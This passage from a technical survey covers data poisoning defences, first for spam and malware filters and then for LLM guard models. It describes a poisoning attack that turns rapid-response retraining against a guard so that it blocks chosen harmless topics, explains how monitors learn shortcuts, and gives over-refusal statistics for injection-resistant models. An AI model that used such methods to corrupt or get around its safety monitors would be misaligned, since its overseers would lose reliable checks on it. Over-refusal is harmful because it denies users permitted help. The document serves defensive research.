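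This attacker is much more powerful than a spammer whose messages always enter the training data as spam. He chooses the labels as well as the contents of his examples, and he knows the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the owner used a training method the attacker didn't expect, removing badly fitted examples prevented much of the damage, but the other defences did not. Koh and colleagues also assume that nobody reads the training data, though a person might notice that the poisoned messages don't form proper sentences.

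They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights, which made good word attacks harder in Lowd and Meek's experiments, generally made poisoning more damaging when the owner removed examples far from the class average. A model with a strong penalty is less able to fit both the poisoned examples and the ordinary ones, so it makes more errors on ordinary mail. A designer who strengthens the penalty to resist padding therefore needs to check whether this also makes poisoning more damaging.

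### Voting among classifiers trained on separate data

Screening fails when a poisoned example looks harmless. Partition voting limits each example's influence, whether or not it looks suspicious. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into *k* parts using a fixed rule, trains one classifier on each part, and has the classifiers vote on every new input.

Suppose 101 classifiers judge a message, and 90 vote "legitimate" while 11 vote "spam". An attacker who inserts one example into the training data reaches only one part, so he can change at most one vote. If he inserts 39 examples and each of them changes a vote, the result is 51 to 50 and the message is still legitimate. With 40 examples, he could change the result to 50 to 51. For a filter with two classes, the number of insertions that cannot change the verdict is

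$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-e}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of votes for the winning class, *n*<sub>2</sub> the number for the other class, and *e* is 1 if a tie would go to the other class and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Deleting an example counts the same as inserting one. Changing an example counts as two, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may appear in another.

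The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the rule and chooses which part each of his examples enters, but the rule must depend only on the example itself. If the owner assigned messages to parts in order of arrival, one extra message would shift all later ones into different parts. Training must also give the same result each time it runs on the same data, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random numbers used.

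The classifiers must not share anything else that depends on the training data. Levine and Feizi found a small error of this kind in an existing training program, which adjusted the images using averages over the whole data set, so they calculated the averages separately for each part. A spam filter would have the same problem if every classifier used the same list of the 10,000 most common words in all of the mail.

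The table shows their results on three image collections. The last column gives the number of training examples that can be inserted or deleted while the method still classifies at least half of the test images correctly and guarantees that those answers won't change.

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
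| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more parts can force the attacker to change more votes, but each classifier then has less data and makes more errors. For the digits, which are easy to recognise, going from 1,200 to 3,000 parts lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and improved the guarantee slightly. For the photographs, going from 50 to 250 parts lowered accuracy by 14.5 points and weakened the guarantee, because the classifiers disagreed more often.

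These guarantees cover much less poisoning than the attacks described earlier used. Nine photographs are 0.018% of the training data, while many of the experiments on spam filters and malware detectors poisoned 1%. Even a unanimous vote among *k* classifiers withstands at most *k*/2 insertions. To withstand 1% poisoning, an owner with *n* examples therefore needs at least 0.02*n* classifiers, which leaves each about 50 examples, however large *n* is. EMBER's 600,000 files would require 12,000 classifiers. A classifier can learn something about handwritten digits from so few examples, but it probably can't learn to recognise most malware.

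Levine and Feizi get much stronger results if the attacker can only change labels. Every classifier can then learn general patterns from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need splitting into parts. With 1,000 parts, the vote classified 89.0% of the photographs correctly, and the median guarantee covered 392 changed labels. This version could suit a company that collects its own files and gets the labels from outsiders, but not a mail service whose users vote on spam, because spammers write some of the messages too.

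The guarantee covers attacks that combine poisoning with a marker only if the marker would not fool the classifiers without any poisoning, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes. More generally, the guarantee is that the vote will be the same as it would have been with clean data, and that vote may be wrong. For example, a spammer might fool most of the classifiers without poisoning by padding his message with enough innocent words.

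### Work on partition voting since 2020

Some later methods divide the data differently. In bagging, the random samples overlap, so one example can be used to train several classifiers, and the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition voting with a guarantee that remains deterministic.

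*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of this limit when it uses the learning method that needs the least data. Better ways of dividing the data could then bring only limited improvements, and larger gains would have to come from classifiers that learn from fewer examples.

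The guarantee also assumes that a poisoned example changes the vote of every classifier trained on it, although one example often won't. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyzes the classifiers' internals to measure how robust the ensemble's vote actually is when an attacker changes labels.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests a single language model and a vote among 20 models against an attack that manipulates 10% of the preference data (examples of which answers people prefer). Depending on the targeted subject and the randomness of the model's output, the attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against the single model and at most 3% of the time against the vote. By the formula above, 20 voters can guarantee a result against at most ten insertions, so voting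 can help against attacks far larger than its guarantee covers. But the experiment reused an existing attack, and the Enron results show how much more an attack can achieve when its designer accounts for the defence.

Splitting training data is harder when examples depend on each other. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies classifiers that use links between items, such as citations between articles. Dividing the links among more than about 30 parts made the vote less accurate than a network that ignored links. The paper's method recovers much of the lost accuracy. But when an attacker could poison both labels and links, the data could typically be split into only about ten parts, which gave hardly any guarantee against even one change.

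### Limits per sender, account or source

An attacker can send thousands of messages from one account, so an owner may prefer to limit the influence of each account rather than each message. The simplest way is to cap how many examples from each account enter the training data.

In the earlier example, 101 attack messages raised a word's SpamBayes score from 0.09 to 0.68. If the owner trains on at most five messages per sender, an attacker with one account can raise it only to 0.17. The cap means he needs more accounts, but with 21 he can get all 101 messages into the training data and still raise the score to 0.68.

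Partition voting can use the same idea. The owner can split the data by any fixed function of an example, including its sender, so that all mail from one sender goes into the same part. Mail from up to 39 senders could not then change the result of the 90 to 11 vote, however many messages each of them sent. The drawback is that all of a large sender's mail goes to one classifier, and the other 100 do not train on it.

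Both limits work only if an attacker can't easily appear as many different sources. In email, a spammer can do this by forging sender addresses. A mail service can instead count each account that reports spam as a source, but Koh and colleagues point out that getting data into a system can be as easy as opening a new account. The service could make fake accounts harder to obtain by requiring a phone number or ignoring accounts less than a year old. These checks don't stop attackers who take over real accounts, because those accounts have genuine owners and histories. Ramachandran and colleagues found spammers hijacking accounts on a large scale.

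An anti-malware company can limit how many files it uses from each supplier, and it has far fewer suppliers than a mail service has users. However, a shared platform that accepts files from anyone may look like a single supplier. Capping the whole platform would then discard mostly files from honest submitters, so the company needs to know who originally submitted each file.

### What the owner pays

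RONI requires a lot of computation because the owner trains several filters for every candidate message. In Barreno and colleagues' unoptimised version, this increased training time about a hundredfold. Partition voting requires less computation for training. Based on Levine and Feizi's figures, training on the photographs takes a total of about 75 minutes on one graphics processor with 50 parts, and about five hours with 1,000 parts. The owner can train the classifiers in parallel, and when new data arrive, he only has to retrain those whose parts have changed. But he has to run every classifier on every input, which matters more for a service that checks millions of messages a day.

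Both methods can also delay learning about new attacks. Barreno and colleagues warn that RONI may reject correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam because they resemble legitimate mail more than old spam. They could not say how often this would happen. Partition voting can cause a delay because its guarantee applies equally to honest and dishonest examples. If a new scam gets 90 votes for "legitimate" and 11 for "spam", neither 39 poisoned messages nor 39 correctly labelled copies of the scam can change that verdict. Caps per source have a similar effect when the first reports of a new scam come from only a few users.

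These defenses also make filters worse at recognizing unusual legitimate mail. Removing the most unusual 5% of each class from the Enron data discards about 200 messages, whether or not anyone is attacking. These are likely to include the only messages in a foreign language or from an unfamiliar profession, so the filter has less chance of learning that such mail is legitimate. Partition voting keeps these messages but divides them among the classifiers. If a company has received 30 messages from a partner abroad, at least 71 of the 101 classifiers are trained without any of them.

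The owner could have a person check rejected examples before discarding them. This is feasible for a small office that rejects about 3% of its mail. At the same rate, a company that collected all new malware would have to check about 17,000 files a day.

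## Safety classifiers for language models

A company that runs a chatbot usually checks requests and answers with a safety classifier, often called a guard model, that enforces a policy on subjects such as weapons or fraud. Some guards instead detect prompt injection, text meant to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions. Most guards are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. Others are probes, small classifiers whose input is the protected model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of the text.

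### Features that the guard learns for itself

Lowd and Meek's spam filters had one feature for each word. A guard converts each token into a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts them based on the surrounding tokens. Its last step, like logistic regression, multiplies the resulting numbers by weights and adds them up. But these numbers depend on the whole text, so "kill" can have a different effect in a question about a computer process than in a threat. Training also fits all the weights jointly without assuming that words are independent, so a guard does not inherently treat a nine-word signature as nine separate pieces of evidence.

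A guard still learns from labels and can learn the wrong rule from them. If every training example containing "kill" is harmful, a guard can classify those examples correctly either by flagging the word or by flagging requests for help with violence. The data doesn't favour the second rule, which the designer wanted, and the first is often easier to learn. Researchers call this a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that guards often rely too heavily on keywords that happen to go with a label, and that their performance drops significantly when the keywords change.

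Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to moderate comments, had this problem before guard models existed. If many abusive comments in the training data mention a religion or a sexual orientation, the classifier can treat the mention itself as evidence of abuse and flag comments from people who are only describing themselves. More recently, *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) examined four widely used moderation classifiers for unfair treatment of minority groups.

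Probes, which classify prompts using a language model's internal activations, can still rely on shortcuts such as telltale words. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly (AUC 1.0). After the researchers removed telltale words, the AUC fell below 0.10. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the probes now usually rated a harmful prompt as safer than a harmless one.

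### Harmless text flagged for single words

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a user who asks for four synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay. One language model answered the request, but a guard that used that model's internal numbers flagged it because of the word "murder".

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, measured such errors in five prompt injection detectors. They tested each of 113 harmless prompts with and without three words that often occur in attacks. The table shows how much harmless text each detector flagged.

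| Detector | Ordinary harmless text | Prompts with three suspicious words | The same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because the ordinary text came from other collections. For ProtectAI, the three words account for 30 percentage points of the errors. For Lakera they account for only about 11, so most of its false positives on these prompts must have another cause. (The paper's summary attributes increases of up to 50% to a single word, but these prompts contained three.)

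Guards usually flagged more harmless prompts when the prompts contained more suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0% to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4 from 0% to 2.7%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none. The increases resemble what happens when a filter counts related words as separate evidence, although the test can't show whether the guards do this internally. The counts are also small, since Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four prompts.

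Language models trained to resist prompt injection make similar mistakes, though they are not separate classifiers. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested one such defence on 61 harmless texts with words like "ignore" and "override". The defended model refused about 70% of them, including documentation on ignoring whitespace when comparing two versions of a file.

Some guards avoid errors on this scale. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, which reasons about a prompt before judging it, flagged 4.8% of XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts containing words such as "kill". But in a separate study, several guards without this reasoning flagged between 0% and 4% of the same set, so the low rate may not be due to the reasoning.

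### Retraining can create a shortcut without an attacker

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) retrained Qwen3Guard to catch more harmful requests. After the simplest version of this retraining, which used 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary harmless ones, the guard flagged 13.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 0.4%. Violent words appeared only in the harmful training examples, so the guard came to treat the words themselves as evidence of harm.

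Karne then tried several changes to the training data. The table shows how each one affected false positives on XSTest and the share of new harmful requests the guard caught, counting only indirectly worded requests that the protected model would have answered.

| Training data | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.4% | 24% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones | 13.7% | 42% |
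| The same, plus harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 9.6% | 4% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, each in several wordings | 9.4% | 89% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with violent words and a penalty on changed scores | 4.8% | 88% |

Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones ruined the guard in this test. These prompts shared an indirect style with many harmful requests, and the guard learned to treat that style as a sign of harmlessness. Matched examples worked better because each style of wording appeared under both labels. The penalty for moving the scores of harmless examples away from their old values may also have helped, but Karne introduced it together with the new examples, so the test can't separate their effects. Even the best version flagged twelve times as many XSTest prompts as the original guard.

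All of these versions had a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary requests because Karne reset the threshold after each round of training. An owner who checked only this overall rate would not notice that the guard had become much worse on one kind of harmless request.

### How a few reported cases become thousands of examples

People keep finding new ways to get harmful requests past safety classifiers, so companies have to retrain the classifiers. But when a new method appears, the company may have seen only a few examples of it. In an approach called rapid response, a language model writes variants of each example, and the classifier then trains on these variants together with ordinary harmless requests. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic uses this approach in its safeguards.

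Huang and colleagues studied an attacker who can plant cases among those a company finds, but can't change the company's harmless examples or its labels. They retrained Llama Guard 4 on 6,000 examples. Half were ordinary requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The other half were variants of 900 found cases, with an average of 3.3 per case. An attacker who planted 18 cases could therefore influence about 60 examples, or 1% of the training data.

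The company multiplies genuine cases by the same factor as the attacker's, so his share of the harmful examples stays at 2%, whether measured as 18 of the 900 original cases or as a share of the 3,000 variants. His share of the whole training set does grow, because the company doesn't multiply its harmless examples. The danger is greatest when genuine cases are scarce, which is also when rapid response is most useful. If a company had found only 20 genuine cases of a new method and the attacker planted 18 more, nearly half of the variants would come from his cases.

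The attack succeeds when variants of a planted case are harmless requests of the kind the attacker wants the guard to block. The company labels them harmful because it believes they are variants of a harmful case. The table shows how much harmless text the retrained guard flagged when 1% of its training data was poisoned. Without poisoning, it flagged almost none.

| Target of the attack | Flagged within the target | Flagged elsewhere |
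|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23%, depending on the format |
| Questions in JSON, a data format | 100% | 0.1% to 8%, depending on the format |
| Questions in plain text | 91% | 0% to 2%, depending on the format |
| Professional law | 98% | 8% to 28% for international law, 0% to 10% for unrelated subjects |
| Five subjects, including law, attacked one at a time | 78% on average | 4.7% on average |
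| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of those that mention Claude |

The guard flagged 96% of econometrics questions when the attack targeted econometrics, but 47% of school biology questions when it targeted biology. The econometrics attack also affected related subjects, such as machine learning. The paper's figures for attacks on requests in general are hard to reconcile. Its introduction gives a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, while its results section gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning.

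Huang and colleagues also found that poisoning through the same process can make a guard miss harmful requests.

Like the focused attack on SpamBayes, this attack puts harmless content into examples labelled as harmful and blocks only what the attacker chooses. But the spammer had to guess the words of a particular message, because SpamBayes raised the scores only of words that the attack messages contained. A guard can generalise from a few legal questions to others with different wording, which makes it better than a filter that counts words but also makes this attack more powerful. About 60 examples were therefore enough to block most of a subject. The attacks on question formats also worked on a different collection of questions, where the guard flagged between 85% and 100% of questions in the targeted format.

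The attacks in the table depended on manipulating the model that writes the variants. When Huang and colleagues planted cases without manipulating that model, the guard flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless requests that mentioned a targeted chatbot. Every attack in the table used Llama Guard 4 as the guard and Google's Gemini models as the generators, so other systems may respond differently. An attacker would also have to plant more cases to reach 1% of a larger training set. With 600,000 examples and the same number of variants per case, that would take about 1,800 planted cases.

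### Screening cases and using a more resistant generator

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In one, a language model inspected each found case before the generator could write variants of it. The model missed 10.3% of the poisoned cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of 300 clean ones. At that miss rate, about two of 18 planted cases would get through and produce six or seven training examples, or about 0.1% of the total. Huang and colleagues don't report how a guard trained on the remaining cases would perform.

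An attacker could compensate by planting more cases. At the average miss rate, he would need about 175 to get 18 past the screening, but he would need only 75 of one type of poisoned case, because the screening missed 24% of them. Removing only the planted text from a case worked badly. In 35% of the detected cases the cleaning left nothing, and in 56% it left traces of the attack. Discarding the whole case is simpler, but the company would lose some genuine examples of new attacks, about 11 of every 300 at a false positive rate of 3.8%.

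The other defence replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. In the attack on professional law, this reduced the share of harmless questions that the guard flagged from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues caution that their attack used fixed, handwritten text, and that other researchers have already broken Meta SecAlign with attacks that adapt to the defence. They expect automated attacks to succeed against any generator.

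A resistant generator could also write worse variants. Huang and colleagues expect a specialised paraphrasing model to do so, but they did not compare how well guards trained with different generators catch new attacks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, the related defence SecAlign refused 45% to 65% of harmless texts that combined security terms with suspicious words. A generator that made similar mistakes might refuse to write variants of some genuine cases.

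The company could also test each retrained guard on harmless requests, sorted by subject and format, before using it. Like the RONI screening test, this check would detect only damage to the kinds of requests it includes. A guard that flagged 98% of legal questions would fail any test that included enough of them. An attack on a rarely mentioned name would be harder to notice. If one request in 1,000 contained the name, blocking nearly all such requests would raise the overall false positive rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Huang and colleagues did not evaluate this check.

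### Why weight limits don't transfer directly

The last step of a guard computes a score of the form

$$s(x)=b+\sum_i w_i\,h_i(x)$$

This looks like a spam filter's score, but the earlier layers now compute each *h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) from the whole text. A spam filter's features are 0 or 1, but a learned feature can also be negative. A weight of −2 and a feature value of 3 contribute −6, as do a weight of +2 and a value of −3. So if a designer forbids negative weights in the last step, training can still produce the same guard by reversing the sign of the feature.

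A cap on the last layer's weights has a similar problem. If a weight can't exceed 0.1, the earlier layers can make the feature ten times as large, so it contributes as much as it would with a weight of 1. To limit a word's influence, the designer would have to limit its effect through every layer.

Forbidding negative weights in all layers would not solve this either. Replacing one word with another can still lower some of the network's input values, as replacing bytes did in the malware detector MalConv. Many language models also combine information from different words using shares that add up to 1, so adding a word can reduce the influence of the others.

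A designer could make a guard monotonic by giving it only a list of the words present and using non-negative weights throughout. The guard would then have to score "how do I kill a Python process" at least as high as "how do I kill", because added words could never lower the score, even when they make the question harmless. This constraint caused many false positives in spam filters and would probably cause even more in guards, though none of the studies described here tested it on one.

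Researchers can instead look for the parts of a network that carry a shortcut. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) trained classifiers on film reviews in which actors' names were linked to the review's verdict. It found components that reacted to the names before the classifier had processed the whole review, and switching off those components reduced the shortcut's effect. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that guards had learned to treat wording typical of a refusal as a sign that an answer was harmless. Suppressing a few components cut the resulting failures from 16.4% to 3.4%.

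This is the closest equivalent to removing a harmful weight, but it requires knowing which shortcut to look for, and the owner of a poisoned guard doesn't know whether the attacker chose law, JSON or a company's name. The relevant information may also be spread widely within the guard. Karne found an internal direction in Qwen3Guard that separated harmful from harmless requests, and another that corresponded to blunter wording. Shifting the guard's internal numbers towards blunter wording, without changing the text, raised the share of requests it flagged from 26% to 91%. When Karne removed the part of this shift that lay along the harm direction, the share still rose to 57%, so limiting one direction would leave much of the effect in place.

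### Scoring a request in segments

Scoring segments separately gives part of the protection of a monotonic classifier without constraining the guard's weights. Suppose the guard scores each paragraph alone, and the company blocks the request if any score exceeds the threshold. Adding harmless paragraphs can't lower the score of a harmful one, because the guard never processes them together. This works only if the added text can't change where the segments begin and end, and it doesn't protect against harmless text added within the harmful paragraph.

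Scoring segments separately might also remove some errors that depend on position. Li and colleagues gave defended chatbots two unrelated harmless questions in one prompt. In the most extreme result, a model refused 6% of the questions in first position and 90% of those in second position. Processing each question alone would remove the difference in position. However, Li and colleagues studied chatbots rather than safety classifiers, and they did not test segment scoring.

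The main drawback of checking segments separately is the loss of context. A moderator may paste an abusive comment and ask how to reply to it. The comment alone looks harmful, and the question that explains it is in another segment. Conversely, several paragraphs may be harmless individually but ask for something harmful together. Running the guard on the whole request as well would catch some of these, and blocking the request if either check flags it would keep the protection against added paragraphs. But the moderator's request would still be blocked, and the false positives of both checks add up. As with spam filters, false positives also become more likely as documents get longer.

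Segment scoring could also make poisoning more damaging. If a guard has learned to flag legal text, one paragraph about a contract would be enough to block a long business report. None of the studies described here measured these effects in a guard retrained on found cases.

### Voting among guards

Partition voting could limit the influence of planted cases, but the company would have to divide the found cases before generating variants. If it trains 101 guards and they all give the same verdict on a request, an attacker has to change 51 votes to reverse it. The roughly 60 variants of his 18 cases could reach 60 different guards if the company divided the finished examples, but at most 18 if it kept all variants of a case together. The generator would also have to work on each case separately, so that a planted case couldn't affect the variants of others.

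Splitting 6,000 examples among 101 guards would leave each with about 59 to train on. This may be less of a problem than it was for malware detectors, because each guard starts from a pretrained language model. But the company would have to run all 101 guards on every request, and a single guard such as Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did not test voting, so its accuracy and its effect on their attack are unknown.

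The vote would not correct shortcuts that all the guards inherited from the same starting model. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) used juries of several language models to judge safety and found that even the best juries remained sensitive to superficial features of the text. Karne's tests of seven monitors, including guards and probes, show why combining classifiers may achieve so little. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. With the overall false positive rate held at 1%, a combination of all seven monitors, in which a flag from any one was enough, missed 184 of the 344 harmful requests in one test, while the best single monitor missed 153.
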